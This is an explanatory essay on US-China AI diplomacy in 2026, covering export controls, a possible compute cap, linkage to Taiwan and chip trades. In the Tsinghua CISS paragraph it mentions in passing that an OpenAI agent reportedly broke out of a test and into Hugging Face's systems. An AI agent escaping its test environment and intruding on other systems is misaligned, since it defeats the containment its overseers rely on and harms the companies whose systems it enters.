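Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind, and said he did not want to open American AI up to China. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

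Trump's position was somewhat flexible. After meeting Xi, he told a Fox News reporter that they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would destroy trillions of dollars in value. At the White House he spoke of "joint guardrails". But he also said that "whoever wins SI wins", and a government that believes this has little reason to give up a lead in exchange for a limit.

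Some people in the industry and in Congress disagree. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humans might not stay in control of AI far more capable than themselves. He wrote that AI researchers would have to depart from the "default path", but he did not ask for a pause in the passages VOA reported. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared his essay and called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

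Chinese officials have asked for cooperation on AI but not for slower development. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in September that the two leaders had agreed to use the dialogue to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). None of the Chinese statements quoted here proposes a limit on computing power. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, said China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, which left the United States to propose much of it. The centre thought rivalry might overshadow the talks, but that they had become more necessary after an OpenAI agent reportedly broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

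China may see any limit on compute, even an equal cap, as a way to make its disadvantage permanent, because American controls already hold its supply down. It may take this view even though it has far less compute to lose. It cited its smaller arsenal in a similar argument against joining nuclear talks.

### Does linkage block agreements or make them possible?

Critics of linkage argue that it lets any one dispute stop everything else. An AI agreement that had to wait for a settlement over Taiwan would probably wait for decades. The United States and China avoided this in 2026 by choosing modest steps, such as the alert channel, that required neither side to give anything up. Critics also object to what a government might trade away. The Heritage Foundation (2026) advised Trump to tell Beijing that American decisions on Taiwan, including arms sales, would not be "bargaining leverage in any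 negotiation".

The case for linkage is that a country rarely accepts a worse position without getting something elsewhere. Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922 in return for a freeze on Pacific bases. Washington could make a similar offer with chips. Suppose the United States had 72 units of compute and China had 10, and they agreed on a limit of 30 each. The limit alone would allow China to triple its compute, but export controls would stop it from buying the chips. The United States could sell China the other 20 units in yearly instalments for as long as China admitted inspectors and stayed within the limit on training runs.

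This trade has two weaknesses. The United States could not recall chips it had already delivered, so the later instalments would have to be worth more to China than breaking the agreement. China may also want American chips less than Washington assumes. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best model they are allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expected further curbs to speed up China's self-sufficiency. Washington may therefore be able to get less for lifting the controls the longer they last.

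China also has supplies to trade. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Each government can reward or punish the other without involving AI. Neither the Senate nor the Kremlin made that kind of bargaining easy over missile defence.

A compute cap would be hard to separate from the chip dispute. Washington can keep export controls out of talks about alerts and testing methods, because those topics do not depend on how many chips China has. But a cap would limit how many chips each country has, so China would raise the controls first. Taiwan would also come up, because no cap could work without records from its chipmaker TSMC. China would object to a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Taiwan takes part in the Asia-Pacific economic summits under the name Chinese Taipei, and negotiators could use the same arrangement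 for a compute agreement unless Beijing first demanded a concession on arms sales.
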